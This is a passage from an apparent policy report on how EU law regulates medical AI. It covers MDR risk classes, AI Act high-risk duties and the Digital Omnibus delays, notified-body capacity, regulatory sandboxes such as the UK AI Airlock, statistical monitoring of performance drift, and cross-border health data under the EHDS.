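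- **Class IIa:** all other software that informs diagnosis or treatment, or that monitors processes in the body.
- **Class I:** all remaining medical software.

The lung program informs a diagnosis, so it can't be lower than class IIa. Class IIb looks most likely, because a missed nodule may delay cancer treatment by months and a harmless one that the program marks may lead to unnecessary surgery. One could argue for class III, since late treatment of lung cancer can be fatal, but the manufacturer would reply that a radiologist also reads every scan. Rule 11 doesn't specify how much the radiologist's review should count.

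From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a **notified body**, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check products before sale. The company chooses and pays the body. The body audits the company's procedures for designing, testing and updating software. It also examines the technical file, including the clinical evidence, although in classes IIa and IIb it may look at only a sample of the company's devices. If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The company then declares that the program meets the law, adds the CE mark and may sell it in every EU country. The body audits the company again at least once a year. Makers of class I software do not need this outside check and sign the declaration on their own responsibility.

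The MDR requires evidence of clinical benefit, but its definition of benefit includes results related to diagnosis. The company can therefore rely on studies showing that the program finds nodules accurately. It doesn't need a randomised trial like MASAI or proof that patients live longer, and cost doesn't affect the decision. A CE mark is much weaker evidence than the academies' first recommendation would require. The EU would have to change the law to make evaluation of "net benefit" compulsory before sale.

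### What the AI Act adds

Short of a ban, the AI Act's strictest duties apply to **high-risk** systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under an EU law on the Act's list, and that law requires an outside body to check the product. The MDR is on the list and requires a notified body to check the lung program, so the program is high-risk. A system can also be high-risk because its use appears in the Act's Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas.

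For medical software, the AI Act relies on the MDR's risk classes. If legislators changed Rule 11 to move some programs from class IIa to class I, those programs would no longer need a notified-body check and would normally no longer count as high-risk under the AI Act.

High-risk status adds duties to those that the company already has:

| Subject | Under the MDR | Added by the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
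| Risk management | Risks to health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Data | Clinical evidence that the device works | Training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, with checks for bias |
| Records | Technical file | Automatic logs of the system's operation |
| Information for the hospital | Instructions for use | Accuracy figures and known limitations, so that staff can interpret the output |
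| Security | Protection against unauthorised access | Protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data |

The company must also design the program so that people can oversee it. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Hospitals that use the program must, among other things, follow its instructions, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The MDR, by contrast, mostly binds manufacturers.

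The data requirement is probably the AI Act's most valuable addition to the MDR. A notified body applying the MDR might accept a study showing that the lung program works well overall. The AI Act also requires the company to examine whether groups such as women or non-smokers were so rare in the training data that the program might miss their cancers.

Lawyers describe the MDR as the specific law and the AI Act as the general one. *Navigating convergence and divergence*, from RAPS, a professional society for people who work on product approvals, identifies risk management as a key area where the two laws meet. Manufacturers don't have to keep a separate file for each law. Official guidance from the MDCG (2025), a group of national device authorities, allows them some flexibility in how they meet the two laws, as long as they comply fully with both. The AI Act also makes its requirements part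 of the assessment under the MDR, so "double regulation" means two sets of requirements but, if all goes well, a single assessment.

Two other laws on the academies' list apply. The GDPR governs the patient data the company uses to train the program and the scans that hospitals feed into it. Under the EHDS, a company that claims its device works with electronic health record systems must meet common technical requirements for exchanging data.

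### Health AI outside the strict duties

A note-taking tool is probably not a medical device if its manufacturer intends it only to document what doctor and patient said, because that purpose is administrative. If it isn't one, it can't become high-risk through product law, and Annex III doesn't mention note-taking, so the company can sell it without a notified body and without the AI Act's high-risk duties. The GDPR still applies, with stricter rules because recordings of consultations contain health data.

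Small changes can make the tool a medical device. If it also suggests a diagnosis or warns about a drug interaction, it informs medical decisions, which puts it in class IIa or higher. AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trial, also worked on doctors' notes, but it gave advice on diagnosis and treatment, so it would almost certainly count as a medical device in the EU. Summaries are harder to classify. A program that shortens a 20-minute conversation to ten lines has to select what is medically important, and authorities could reasonably disagree on whether that still counts as administrative work.

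The launch notice's claim that the whole health sector is high-risk is therefore too broad, as a few examples show:

| AI system | Medical device? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that marks lung nodules | Yes, class IIa or higher | Yes, through product law |
| Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency | Usually | Yes, through Annex III |
| Software with which a public authority decides who is entitled to healthcare | No | Yes, through Annex III |
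| Software that sets individual prices for health insurance | No | Yes, through Annex III |
| Medical software in class I | Yes | Usually not |
| Note-taking tool | Usually not | No |
| Appointment scheduler | No | Usually not |
| General chatbot that people ask about symptoms | Not if its developer has no medical purpose in mind | No |

Hospital-built software is another probable exception. The MDR lets hospitals make devices for their own use without a notified body, provided that no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. Because no notified body has to check it, such software doesn't meet the conditions for entering the high-risk category through product law, even if it does the same job as a commercial product.

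The claim is closer to the truth for image analysis. FoxxeLabs' *EU Commission Releases Healthcare AI Study as August 2026 Compliance Deadline Looms* reports that about 75% of the AI medical devices on sale are for radiology, and that all but one of those are in class IIa or higher. These figures come from a secondary source and are only a rough guide, but they fit Rule 11, under which hardly any program that helps to read scans could be in class I.

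The amendments of July 2026 narrowed the category slightly. A safety component now has to serve a safety purpose, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent website's list of the changes. AI that only makes a device more convenient or efficient doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An assistant that helps staff find the right menu on a CT scanner would no longer risk being classed as high-risk just because the scanner is a medical device. The change doesn't help the lung program, which is itself the product and not a component.

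Sorting systems by purpose spares harmless software from strict rules, but a system's purpose doesn't always match the harm it can do. A note-taking tool that gets doses wrong could injure more people than a lung program if a radiologist checks everything the program marks. People also use general chatbots for medical advice, whether or not the developers intended it. If the academies want strict rules for such tools, aligning the AI Act with the MDR won't be enough, because these tools can fall outside the strict parts of both.

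### Later deadlines and less overlap

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that prices health insurance. This is a delay of 16 months.
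- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk through product law, such as the lung program. This is a delay of 12 months.

Parliament backed the changes in mid-June 2026 and stressed in its press release, *AI Act* (2026), that the law's main provisions and risk-based approach would remain. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines*), less than a week before the original deadline for the Annex III uses.

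The delay came about because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, according to the law's recitals, which are reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law but aren't binding by themselves. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to the readiness of support such as these standards. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will now start even if the standards are late again.

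If the company sells the first copy of its lung program before 2 August 2028, it may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This exemption for existing products spares companies from recertifying programs that hospitals already use, but it also gives them a reason to delay major improvements, because an improved version would have to meet the requirements.

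The Omnibus also tries to reduce overlap with product law, mainly by giving the Commission a new power to exempt particular products from individual AI Act requirements if product law already protects people equally well. The Commission would use delegated acts, which are detailed rules that take effect unless Parliament or Council objects. For example, the MDR already requires manufacturers to monitor how their devices perform after sale, so the Commission might decide that a company which does this properly has also met most or all of the AI Act's monitoring duty. An exemption from the AI Act's training data requirements would be harder to justify, because the MDR has no equally detailed rules on training data.

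The recitals list some smaller measures. Companies may run one quality management system for both laws. By 1 August 2027, a year before the requirements apply to devices, the Commission must publish guidelines on combining them. It should also ask Europe's standards organisations for standards that cover the AI Act and product law together, so that a manufacturer could follow one document instead of two.

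This is close to what the academies requested, and it keeps medical devices fully within the AI Act unless equivalent protection exists. But the recital that explains the Commission's new power sets no deadline for using it, so a manufacturer designing a product today can't know which duties will still apply in 2028.

### Too few notified bodies

The notified bodies that check products against the rules lack sufficient capacity, according to *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026), a report by HealthAI, an organisation that works on the regulation of health AI. More generally, HealthAI found that standards, guidance and other support arrive later than the duties they are meant to support. It published the report in May 2026, before the Omnibus postponed those duties. The postponement has made the mismatch smaller, but does not itself increase the number of trained assessors.

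To check the lung program under both laws, a notified body needs experts in medical devices and in machine learning, as well as separate permission to work under the AI Act. The Omnibus lets organisations seek designation under the MDR and the AI Act through a single application and procedure. It also lets bodies that already work under the MDR assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions, without waiting for the new designation. A list of codes will show which types of AI each body is competent to assess.

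The 18 months end in late January 2028, about six months before the high-risk duties apply to devices. A notified body that hasn't obtained its AI Act designation by then will be unable to certify AI products when manufacturers most need it to. The MDR lets many older devices stay on the market under the previous rules only until 31 December 2028, including software that was in class I and now needs a notified body for the first time. Manufacturers of these older devices and of AI products will probably be competing for the same assessors that year.

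Large companies can cope with a queue more easily than a start-up with one product and enough money for 18 months. The company behind the lung program would benefit from asking notified bodies about their AI Act plans before choosing one, since changing bodies halfway through causes delays.

### The proposed revision of the MDR

On 16 December 2025, while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR and the related regulation on laboratory tests. According to a European Parliament summary, the revision is meant to reduce the burden on manufacturers. Amand-Eeckhout (2026) reports for Parliament's research service that an evaluation of the current rules had found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays before patients get new devices. The delays matter for the argument about safety because patients can also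 come to harm while waiting for a useful device to be certified.

The proposal would replace the five-year limit on device certificates with periodic reviews. It would also move some software into a lower class. Some programs for less serious conditions might fall to class I, but the lung program is unlikely to, because missing a cancer can seriously harm the patient.

The most disputed change in the Commission's proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, so the EU has to build the requirements into the rules for each sector.

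The Omnibus has just made the same move for machinery. It put machinery into Section B and required the Commission to write the AI Act's main high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, and to have them apply by 2 August 2028 so that no legal gap arises. With an equally firm guarantee for medical devices, the lung program would face much the same requirements as before, but in one law. Without that guarantee, the AI-specific requirements could be weaker or arrive years late.

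Two votes in December 2026 moved the revision forward:

- On **3 December**, Parliament's public health committee (SANT) adopted its position. It largely retains the Commission's proposal and adds certain changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* presents the result as simpler approval for medical devices.
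- On **8 December**, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its "general approach", the position with which it goes into negotiations.

Neither vote makes law, because the committee vote does not settle the whole Parliament's position, and Parliament and the Council must agree on one text. Both positions seem to loosen the AI Act's rules for medical devices, judging by criticism from TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical testing organisations. It objected to "exemptions from the AI Act" on the day of the committee vote and to lower AI safety requirements on the day of the Council vote.

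If the revision takes effect before August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply directly to medical devices. The maker of the lung program could spend money now preparing for duties that might disappear, or wait and risk having too little time if the negotiations fail. Work on representative data and bias would be the safest to fund now, because some version of those requirements will probably remain in either law.

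### One set of rules or two

During the final negotiations on the AI Act, the manufacturers' trade associations MedTech Europe and COCIR and 11 other health organisations wrote to EU policymakers to ask that the Act be consistent with the device laws, according to Medtech Insight's *What Changes To The AI Act Would Benefit Medtech Most?*. Beyond the manufacturers, speakers at a conference in Barcelona also called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products, as RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reported.

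Industry has been fairly happy with the revision so far. In July 2026, the German industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomed many improvements in the health committee's draft (press release *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung*, 2026). Other German manufacturers' associations worry more about their own government. Elektroniknet's *Wo es regulatorisch gerade (und immer noch) hakt* summarizes the positions of three of them and concludes that national reforms threaten to create new problems where the EU is easing the burden.

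The main arguments for a single law are cost and delay. Each additional requirement means more documents, more questions from the notified body and more months before sale. Two laws can also use different terms for similar things, and authorities in 27 countries may interpret the combination differently. The paperwork argument is weaker, because manufacturers are already allowed to combine their files and the Omnibus lets the Commission remove real duplicates. The shortage of notified bodies is harder to dismiss, because safe products will also be delayed if few of these bodies obtain an AI Act designation.

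TÜV-Verband argues that the revision would mean fewer independent checks, and that this combines badly with weaker rules on AI. In *Medizinprodukte*, its statement on the Council vote, the association welcomes some progress but proposes a different way to save money. Manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety would get lighter and cheaper checks, while the general requirements would stay the same. This would suit established companies better than newcomers.

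The revision would reduce the kind of testing that TÜV-Verband's members sell, so they would lose business and manufacturers would save money. These interests don't make either side's argument wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, such as in the Omnibus. According to its recitals, which Parliament and Council approved in the summer of 2026, the AI Act deals with risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour and complements product law "without duplicating" it. If that is right, moving medical devices to Section B would remove protection unless the MDR gained equivalent rules. The European Commission also describes the AI Act and the device regulations together as "a clear framework", which is hard to reconcile with its proposal to separate them.

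Patients have interests on both sides, since both unsafe devices and late ones harm them. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body representing employers, trade unions and civil society groups, including consumer organisations, takes a middle position. In *Targeted revision of the EU rules for medical devices*, the committee welcomes simpler rules if they safeguard patient safety, public health and trust. It also wants notified bodies in different countries to reach consistent decisions and small companies to be spared uncertainty. These aims are sensible but don't settle whether devices should stay in Section A.

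The academies don't take a side in their launch notice either. They want risks to be understood, data to be representative and monitoring to be continuous, which implies that they could accept a single law only if it kept the AI Act's requirements on those subjects.

The EU could also reduce the friction without deciding the larger question. HealthAI's *Turning the EU AI Act into action for health across Europe* recommends that AI authorities and device regulators rehearse joint supervision before the high-risk duties take effect. They could take a product like the lung program through both sets of requirements and record where the two conflict. This would take few resources and show legislators how much of the double burden is real before they remove devices from the AI Act. HealthAI also wants the EU to clarify how the EHDS fits in and to harmonise the rules on who pays for medical AI.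 A product can have a CE mark that is valid in 27 countries even though hardly any health insurer will pay for it.

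## Testing AI before wide use and monitoring it afterwards

A notified body certifies a product on evidence that usually comes from a few hospitals and one version of the software. The academies also want supervised testing in regulatory sandboxes before a system comes into wide use, and monitoring for as long as hospitals use it. Their fifth recommendation, on the learning health system, is for secure data platforms and "feedback loops", and their tenth is for independent monitoring, audits and "corrective mechanisms". In its launch notice, EASAC doesn't suggest who should carry out the audits or fund them.

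### How a sandbox works

The AI Act already requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other countries. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, four months earlier than the Council had wanted, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The maker of the lung program could apply to a national sandbox if it was unsure how a rule affected its product. For instance, it might not know whether a radiologist's quick look at each marked scan counts as adequate human oversight. These sandboxes are open to all industries, so the company would compete for a place with banks and recruitment firms. Small companies normally take part for free.

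If the authority accepts the company, the two agree on a written plan that sets out what to test, on which data and for how long. The safest option for patients is to run the program in the background, so that the treating doctors never see its output. If doctors acted on the output of an uncertified program, the MDR's rules on clinical studies would apply, including ethical review and informed consent. The authority can stop the test if serious risks appear that the company can't reduce. The company remains liable for any harm, but it doesn't face fines under the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

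During a sandbox test, the authority learns where a rule is ambiguous or hard to follow, and it can then write guidance for other companies. At the end, it writes an exit report that the company can show to its notified body. The notified body must take the report into account and may work faster because of it, but the report is not a certificate. Proving that patients benefit still requires a trial, because a sandbox test usually lasts a few months and has no comparison group.

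The lung program falls under two laws, so it would help to involve both sets of regulators. OECD's *AI in healthcare* recommends sandboxes that medical device and AI authorities oversee together. Other design questions are still open, including how large a sandbox should be, who may enter, how long a product may stay and what say civil society should have. A session at the European Health Forum Gastein, *Regulatory sandboxes as innovation partnerships*, was due to discuss these questions two days after the academies' launch.

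The Commission's AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox, but only for systems that it alone supervises. Cuatrecasas explains that these don't include products under EU product law, so the lung program would not be eligible. A general chatbot could be eligible if the same company built both the chatbot and the underlying model. Access to the sandbox might be useful for such chatbots, since the strict rules mostly don't cover them.

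### Britain's AI Airlock

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has run a sandbox for medical AI since spring 2024. The AI Act doesn't apply there, but British device law is based on older EU directives and raises many of the same questions.

The MHRA accepted five of 40 applications for the pilot, and four of the five companies finished, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). One of them, AutoMedica, tested a way to stop a language model from inventing facts by having it look up passages in official British treatment guidelines before answering. Over 436 medical questions, this system invented no facts, while a baseline model did so 23 times.

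For the second phase, the agency chose seven of 51 applicants. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers these cases:

| Product | Task | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes of consultations | Many notes may have gone beyond the tool's stated purpose |
| Nu and Aegis | Chat and monitoring for weight loss | Experts saw a medical device once the app explained a patient's own test results |
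| Safe Summarisation | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | The checks used in monitoring can also decide whether an update goes ahead |
| Eye2Gene | Helps identify genetic eye disease | With few patients, it is hard to define a reliable alarm |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by urgency | Good overall accuracy can hide poor results for some skin tones |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | It is unclear when an update that improves accuracy needs a new assessment |
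| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | It found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, so their count may be a poor yardstick |

The TORTUS case is the most instructive because the company compared laboratory results with results from normal use. It tested two safeguards. The first, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. The second, which stops people from manipulating the model, worked well in the laboratory but made no significant difference in practice because the doctors weren't trying to manipulate it. About 39% of real notes showed signs of content outside the tool's purpose, such as a possible diagnosis, when no safeguards were active, and the share was still 20% when they were. Medical device law relies on a tool's stated purpose, and this result suggests that the purpose can be a poor guide to what a language model writes.

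The evidence from the Airlock is limited. Only three of the seven products were tested on data, and experts discussed the other four in workshops. Even the "real-world" testing used past or synthetic data and had no effect on patients' care. This protected patients, but it couldn't show how the products would change doctors' decisions. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies also ran all the tests and analyses themselves.

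An outside evaluator found that participants liked the programme but wanted it to produce clearer guidance. The agency has passed findings from the Airlock to the national commission that advises it on new rules for medical AI, according to the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025). The third phase, announced on 6 October 2026, will focus on monitoring devices after they go on sale, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page. The government is providing £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost* (2026). That is about £170,000 per product if the agency again takes seven products a year.

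A sandbox that costs this much and has places for about one applicant in eight can't be a compulsory step for all medical AI. It makes more sense for products that raise a question regulators haven't answered yet. The EU's timetable is also tight. The Airlock's second phase took about 11 months from the call for applications to the end of the analysis. If a national sandbox opened on the last permitted day and worked at the same speed, its first companies would finish in July 2028, a few weeks before the high-risk duties start to apply to medical devices.

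### Why a system's performance changes

Performance drift is a change in a system's accuracy over time. It can happen even if nobody changes the software, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner whose images look slightly different, starts treating patients from another district, or has doctors who begin to order scans for milder symptoms. Updates by the manufacturer or by the company that supplies the underlying language model can also cause drift.

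When the Covid-19 pandemic began, many American hospitals were using a program that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that in 24 hospitals, daily alerts rose by 43% between the three weeks before the first Covid patients and the three weeks after, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of these alerts may have been right, since Covid patients were very ill, so the figures don't show how far accuracy fell. But staff had to deal with more than twice as many alerts per patient. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

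Drift can be milder. Octopath detected about 91% of what it was looking for, but the figure varied noticeably from week to week. The MHRA attributes this variation to changes in the mix of patients, though some of it may be chance, because there are few cases each week.

In one pilot project, the British company Newton's Tree installed a monitoring dashboard called FAMOS at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow to spot such problems early in programs that read chest X-rays. FAMOS tracks the quality of the images, the pattern of the program's answers, and how often staff agree with them. None of these requires knowing the right diagnosis, so the dashboard can show a change within hours, whereas a missed cancer may take a year to be discovered.

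Each measure is indirect. If staff agree with the program 99% of the time, the program may be excellent or staff may have stopped checking it. To find out which, reviewers had to examine individual reports. They looked at 180 and found a pattern of over-reliance at one of the two hospitals, with fatigue and time pressure among the causes. The interim results also showed twice as many image flaws in Glasgow as in Leeds. According to the MHRA, there is still no good method for deciding how large a change should trigger an alarm.

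### Existing duties to monitor and report

Manufacturers and hospitals already have duties under the MDR, and the AI Act will add more in August 2028 if devices stay within its scope:

| | MDR, now | AI Act, for devices from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Collects data on the device in use, reports serious incidents and corrects faults | Follows a monitoring plan for the AI throughout its lifetime |
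| Hospital | Can report incidents, and must do so in some countries | Monitors the system, informs the manufacturer of problems and suspends use if there is a risk |
| Notified body | Audits the manufacturer at least once a year | Checks the AI requirements as part of the same work |
| National authority | Assesses incidents and can order a product off the market | Also enforces the AI-specific rules |

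The lung program's manufacturer has 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority, ten if a patient has died and two if there is a serious threat to public health. The company must also update its safety report every year if the program is in class IIb, or at least every two years if it is in class IIa.

These rules work well for a device that breaks but less well for drift, because somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. If the lung program and the radiologist both miss a nodule, the miss looks like an ordinary human mistake when the cancer appears a year later, perhaps at another hospital. The MHRA found that manufacturers and users in Britain make too little use of the reporting systems, and that drift is often detected only after it has done harm, if at all.

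Responsibility for monitoring AI within a hospital can also be unclear. Leeds Teaching Hospitals' *Proactive AI monitoring in radiology* describes confusion over whether vendors, clinicians or IT staff should do it. Under EU law, manufacturers do most of the monitoring of their own products. The academies' call for *independent* monitoring therefore goes beyond both laws, although much of the tenth recommendation resembles them.

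### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a hospital sees 200 patients a year who really have the disease, and its program is supposed to detect 90% of them. Even if nothing is wrong, the program won't find exactly 180 every year. The usual 95% margin for chance is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the sensitivity (0.9) and n the number of true cases (200). This gives about ±4 percentage points, so any result between 86% and 94% is unremarkable.

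If the sensitivity falls to 85%, the program will miss ten more patients a year, but the hospital has only about a 60% chance of getting a result below 86%. The fall is harder to detect if the original 90% also came from one year of the hospital's own data, because then both figures are uncertain. The margin of error for the difference between two such years is about 6.5 points, which is larger than the five-point fall.

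If ten such hospitals pool their data, they have 2,000 cases a year and a margin of about ±1.3 points, so a five-point fall at all ten would be obvious. They would also find it sooner, since together they reach 200 cases in about five weeks. This is a strong argument for joint monitoring when a problem has the same cause everywhere, such as a faulty update.

Pooled monitoring is much weaker when the cause of a decline is local. If a new scanner lowers sensitivity by five percentage points at one of ten hospitals, the pooled figure falls by only half a point, from 90% to 89.5%. That is well within the margin, so the other hospitals' good results would hide the problem. A joint system therefore also has to report each hospital's figures separately, but the affected hospital's figure would rest on only 200 cases. Indirect measures such as image quality are more useful for detecting local problems.

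Large countries could also pool data on their own. Germany or France could easily find ten hospitals with enough lung cancer patients. The EU matters more for small countries, for rare diseases such as those Eye2Gene identifies, and for small groups of patients. If one patient in ten belongs to a group, the hospital sees 20 true cases from that group a year, and the margin is about ±13 points, compared with ±4 for ten hospitals. The statistical case for the "joint oversight" EASAC wants across all member states is strongest in these situations. The hospitals would still have to record diagnoses in the same way and note which software version they used, which depends on shared data infrastructure.

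More frequent checks don't solve the problem, because they produce more false alarms. A hospital that compared its result with the 95% margin every month would get at least one false alarm in almost half of all years, even if the program's performance was stable. If the alarms are usually false, staff will learn to ignore them. The MHRA advises manufacturers to justify their limits on clinical as well as statistical grounds. For example, a two-point fall might be acceptable for a program that sorts routine scans, but not for one that selects which scans no doctor will read.

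### What AI can learn from routine care

In a learning health system, hospitals use such findings to improve care. If the lung program does badly on images from a new scanner, the manufacturer can collect those images with their confirmed diagnoses and retrain the program on them. This retraining is the simplest form of the "feedback loop" in the fifth recommendation, and it could also help patient groups that were poorly represented in the original training data.

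Records of care show what happened to patients after doctors treated them, which can mislead a program trained on them. The best-known example comes from American research in the 1990s on predicting who would die of pneumonia. The models rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients were actually in more danger, so hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the models to decide who could go home might have sent asthmatics away.

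An AI system that influences treatment can distort the data later used to retrain it, and more effective systems distort it more. Suppose a program warns nurses about 100 patients, 40 of whom would get worse without help. The nurses act on the warnings, and only ten get worse. If the manufacturer retrains the program on these records without accounting for the nurses' help, the new version will put such patients' risk at 10%, although it is 40% without help, and may stop warning about them.

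Retraining can also reinforce a program's mistakes. Doctors mostly do further tests on the patients it flags, so the cancers it misses may stay in the records as healthy scans, which are then used to retrain it. The same problem arises if the "correct" answers used in retraining are the program's own earlier outputs, which a busy doctor accepted without much thought.

Developers can reduce these risks by recording what the AI advised and how staff responded, and by having specialists check a random sample of patients whom the program didn't flag. They could also withhold some warnings at random to see what happens, but that would be hard to justify for a serious illness. They also need a separate set of test cases that they never use for training. The MHRA warns that a shared reference dataset loses its value if companies train on it, and can go out of date.

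The fifth recommendation is for "adaptive improvement" with transparency and accountability. This doesn't require a program that changes itself continuously, and hospitals have little reason to want one. Occasional updates, each tested first, bring most of the benefit and leave a version that auditors can examine.

### Approving updates in advance

If regulators require a new assessment for every update, patients may have to wait months for a correction, but if they require none, a company could gradually turn a certified product into a different one. PANProfiler's developer faced this problem when it updated the software from version 1.0 to 1.1, which improved accuracy without changing the purpose or risk class.

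One solution is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies for approval, and the assessor approves the plan along with the product. For the lung program, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version still finds at least 90% of nodules in a fixed test set and doesn't raise more false alarms. Using the program on children would fall outside the plan and require a new assessment.

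NHS England, which runs the English health service, worked out such a plan for Safe Summarisation. It covers changes to the language model's instructions, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring itself. Each kind of change has its own trigger and evidence requirements, and a person has to sign it off. Monitoring is continuous and includes measuring how often the summaries contain invented facts or leave something out. An update that fails on the same measures is blocked.

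These plans can miss changes outside the software. The makers of DeepX AI considered gradually reducing how often a clinician has to confirm its results. This might not alter the model's code, but it could change the risk to patients more than completely retraining the model would. The MHRA therefore concludes that the technical type of a change doesn't show how significant it is.

A British draft law of 2026 would allow these plans for products that an outside body has to check. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale don't count as substantial modifications if the manufacturer specified them in advance and they were part of the first assessment. Until this rule applies to devices, the lung program's maker has to clear significant changes with its notified body under the MDR.

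### Who pays for audits and what happens after a failure

Manufacturers currently pay for most outside checks through fees to their notified bodies. This puts the cost on those who profit from the product, but it makes the auditor depend on the company it audits. Hospitals would be more independent auditors and know their own patients, but a small hospital can't afford a data team, and its 200 cases would be too few to show much. Taxpayers could fund the audits, as they fund the Airlock, although its £1.2 million a year covers only a few products. Manufacturers could instead pay a levy that the national authority would use to hire auditors. This would keep the cost with industry without letting companies choose who checks them, but it would probably raise prices. The trade magazine article *Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026) argues that the UK, the EU and the US have all shifted oversight of medical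 AI towards real-world use this year, and that patients and developers will benefit only if somebody enforces and funds the monitoring.

When a certified device fails, the law requires the manufacturer to correct it, warn its customers or recall it. The notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, and the national authority can order the product off the market. But there is no agreed definition of when a drop in a program's accuracy, for example from 90% to 86%, counts as a failure.

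Switching a system off can also harm patients. A breast screening service that has used AI to cut its reading workload by 44%, as in the MASAI trial, can't quickly find enough radiologists to take that work back. It would need a fallback, such as returning to the previous version or letting the program sort scans while two radiologists read the doubtful ones. If the previous version has the same fault, the service may have to postpone appointments. Hospitals therefore need to know how long they could manage without a system before they buy it.

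## Health data for building and checking AI

Hospitals need data they can share and compare if they want to pool their results or help a manufacturer retrain a program. In the sixth recommendation, EASAC and FEAM ask the EU to "incentivise cross-border data ecosystems" with common standards, privacy safeguards and "clear data stewardship", which presumably means a named body is responsible for each dataset. They also call for cross-border exchange of anonymised data and for research on methods that need less data.

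### One blood test in two countries

Interoperability is the ability of computer systems to exchange data and interpret them in the same way. Suppose a German laboratory measures a patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, and reports 1.2 mg/dL, which is normal for most men. A Swedish laboratory would report the same result as 106 µmol/L. If a program trained on German records received only the number 106, it would treat it as 106 mg/dL, almost 90 times the actual value, and indicate kidney failure.

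Creatinine units are easy to convert, because 1 mg/dL is always 88.4 µmol/L. Test names are harder to match, since one hospital may store the test as "CREA" and another as "S-Krea". LOINC, an international code system for laboratory tests, replaces such names with numbers, but it has separate codes for creatinine in mg/dL (2160-0) and in µmol/L (14682-9). A program that looks for only one code will treat patients whose results use the other as untested. Laboratories also use different chemical methods, some of which give slightly higher values because they react to other substances in the blood. A conversion table can't remove that difference, so the record should include the method too.

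For treatment, all electronic health record systems will have to comply with a common European exchange format, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *European Health Data Space*. A platform called MyHealth@EU will carry records between countries, for example when a patient moves. The rules for research data are looser. Public catalogues will describe the available datasets, and any dataset produced with public money must have a quality label covering its completeness, its coding standards and the population it represents. A researcher could learn from the label that the Swedish values are in µmol/L, but would still have to convert them.

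Martí-Bonmatí told Europa Press that the working group disagreed about how to reconcile common data standards with national autonomy. One argument for a common standard is that it requires fewer translations between formats. If 27 countries each have their own format, they need translations between 351 pairs of countries, but with a shared format they need only 27. But replacing record systems is expensive, and a country's codes may be tied to how it pays its hospitals.

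Countries can avoid most of this conflict by keeping their own codes at home and translating data only when they share them. Translation loses detail where the local codes are finer than the common ones, and somebody has to update it whenever either set of codes changes. The wording of the sixth recommendation fits this compromise, since the academies want to "incentivise" sharing but to "mandate" evaluation. The OECD similarly wants the EU to encourage shared standards for what data mean. Encouragement will probably need funding, because the hospital that pays for the translation gets little of the benefit.

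### A request under the EHDS

Secondary use means using health data for purposes other than treating the patient, such as research or training AI. Suppose the maker of the lung program wants to test it on CT scans from Spain and Sweden. The EHDS regulation, which EUR-Lex publishes, sets out the procedure:

1. The company sends a single application to a **health data access body**, the national authority that handles such requests. It names everyone who will see the data, describes the scans it needs, and explains the purpose and the expected benefit. Training and testing algorithms is an allowed purpose. Setting insurance premiums is not.
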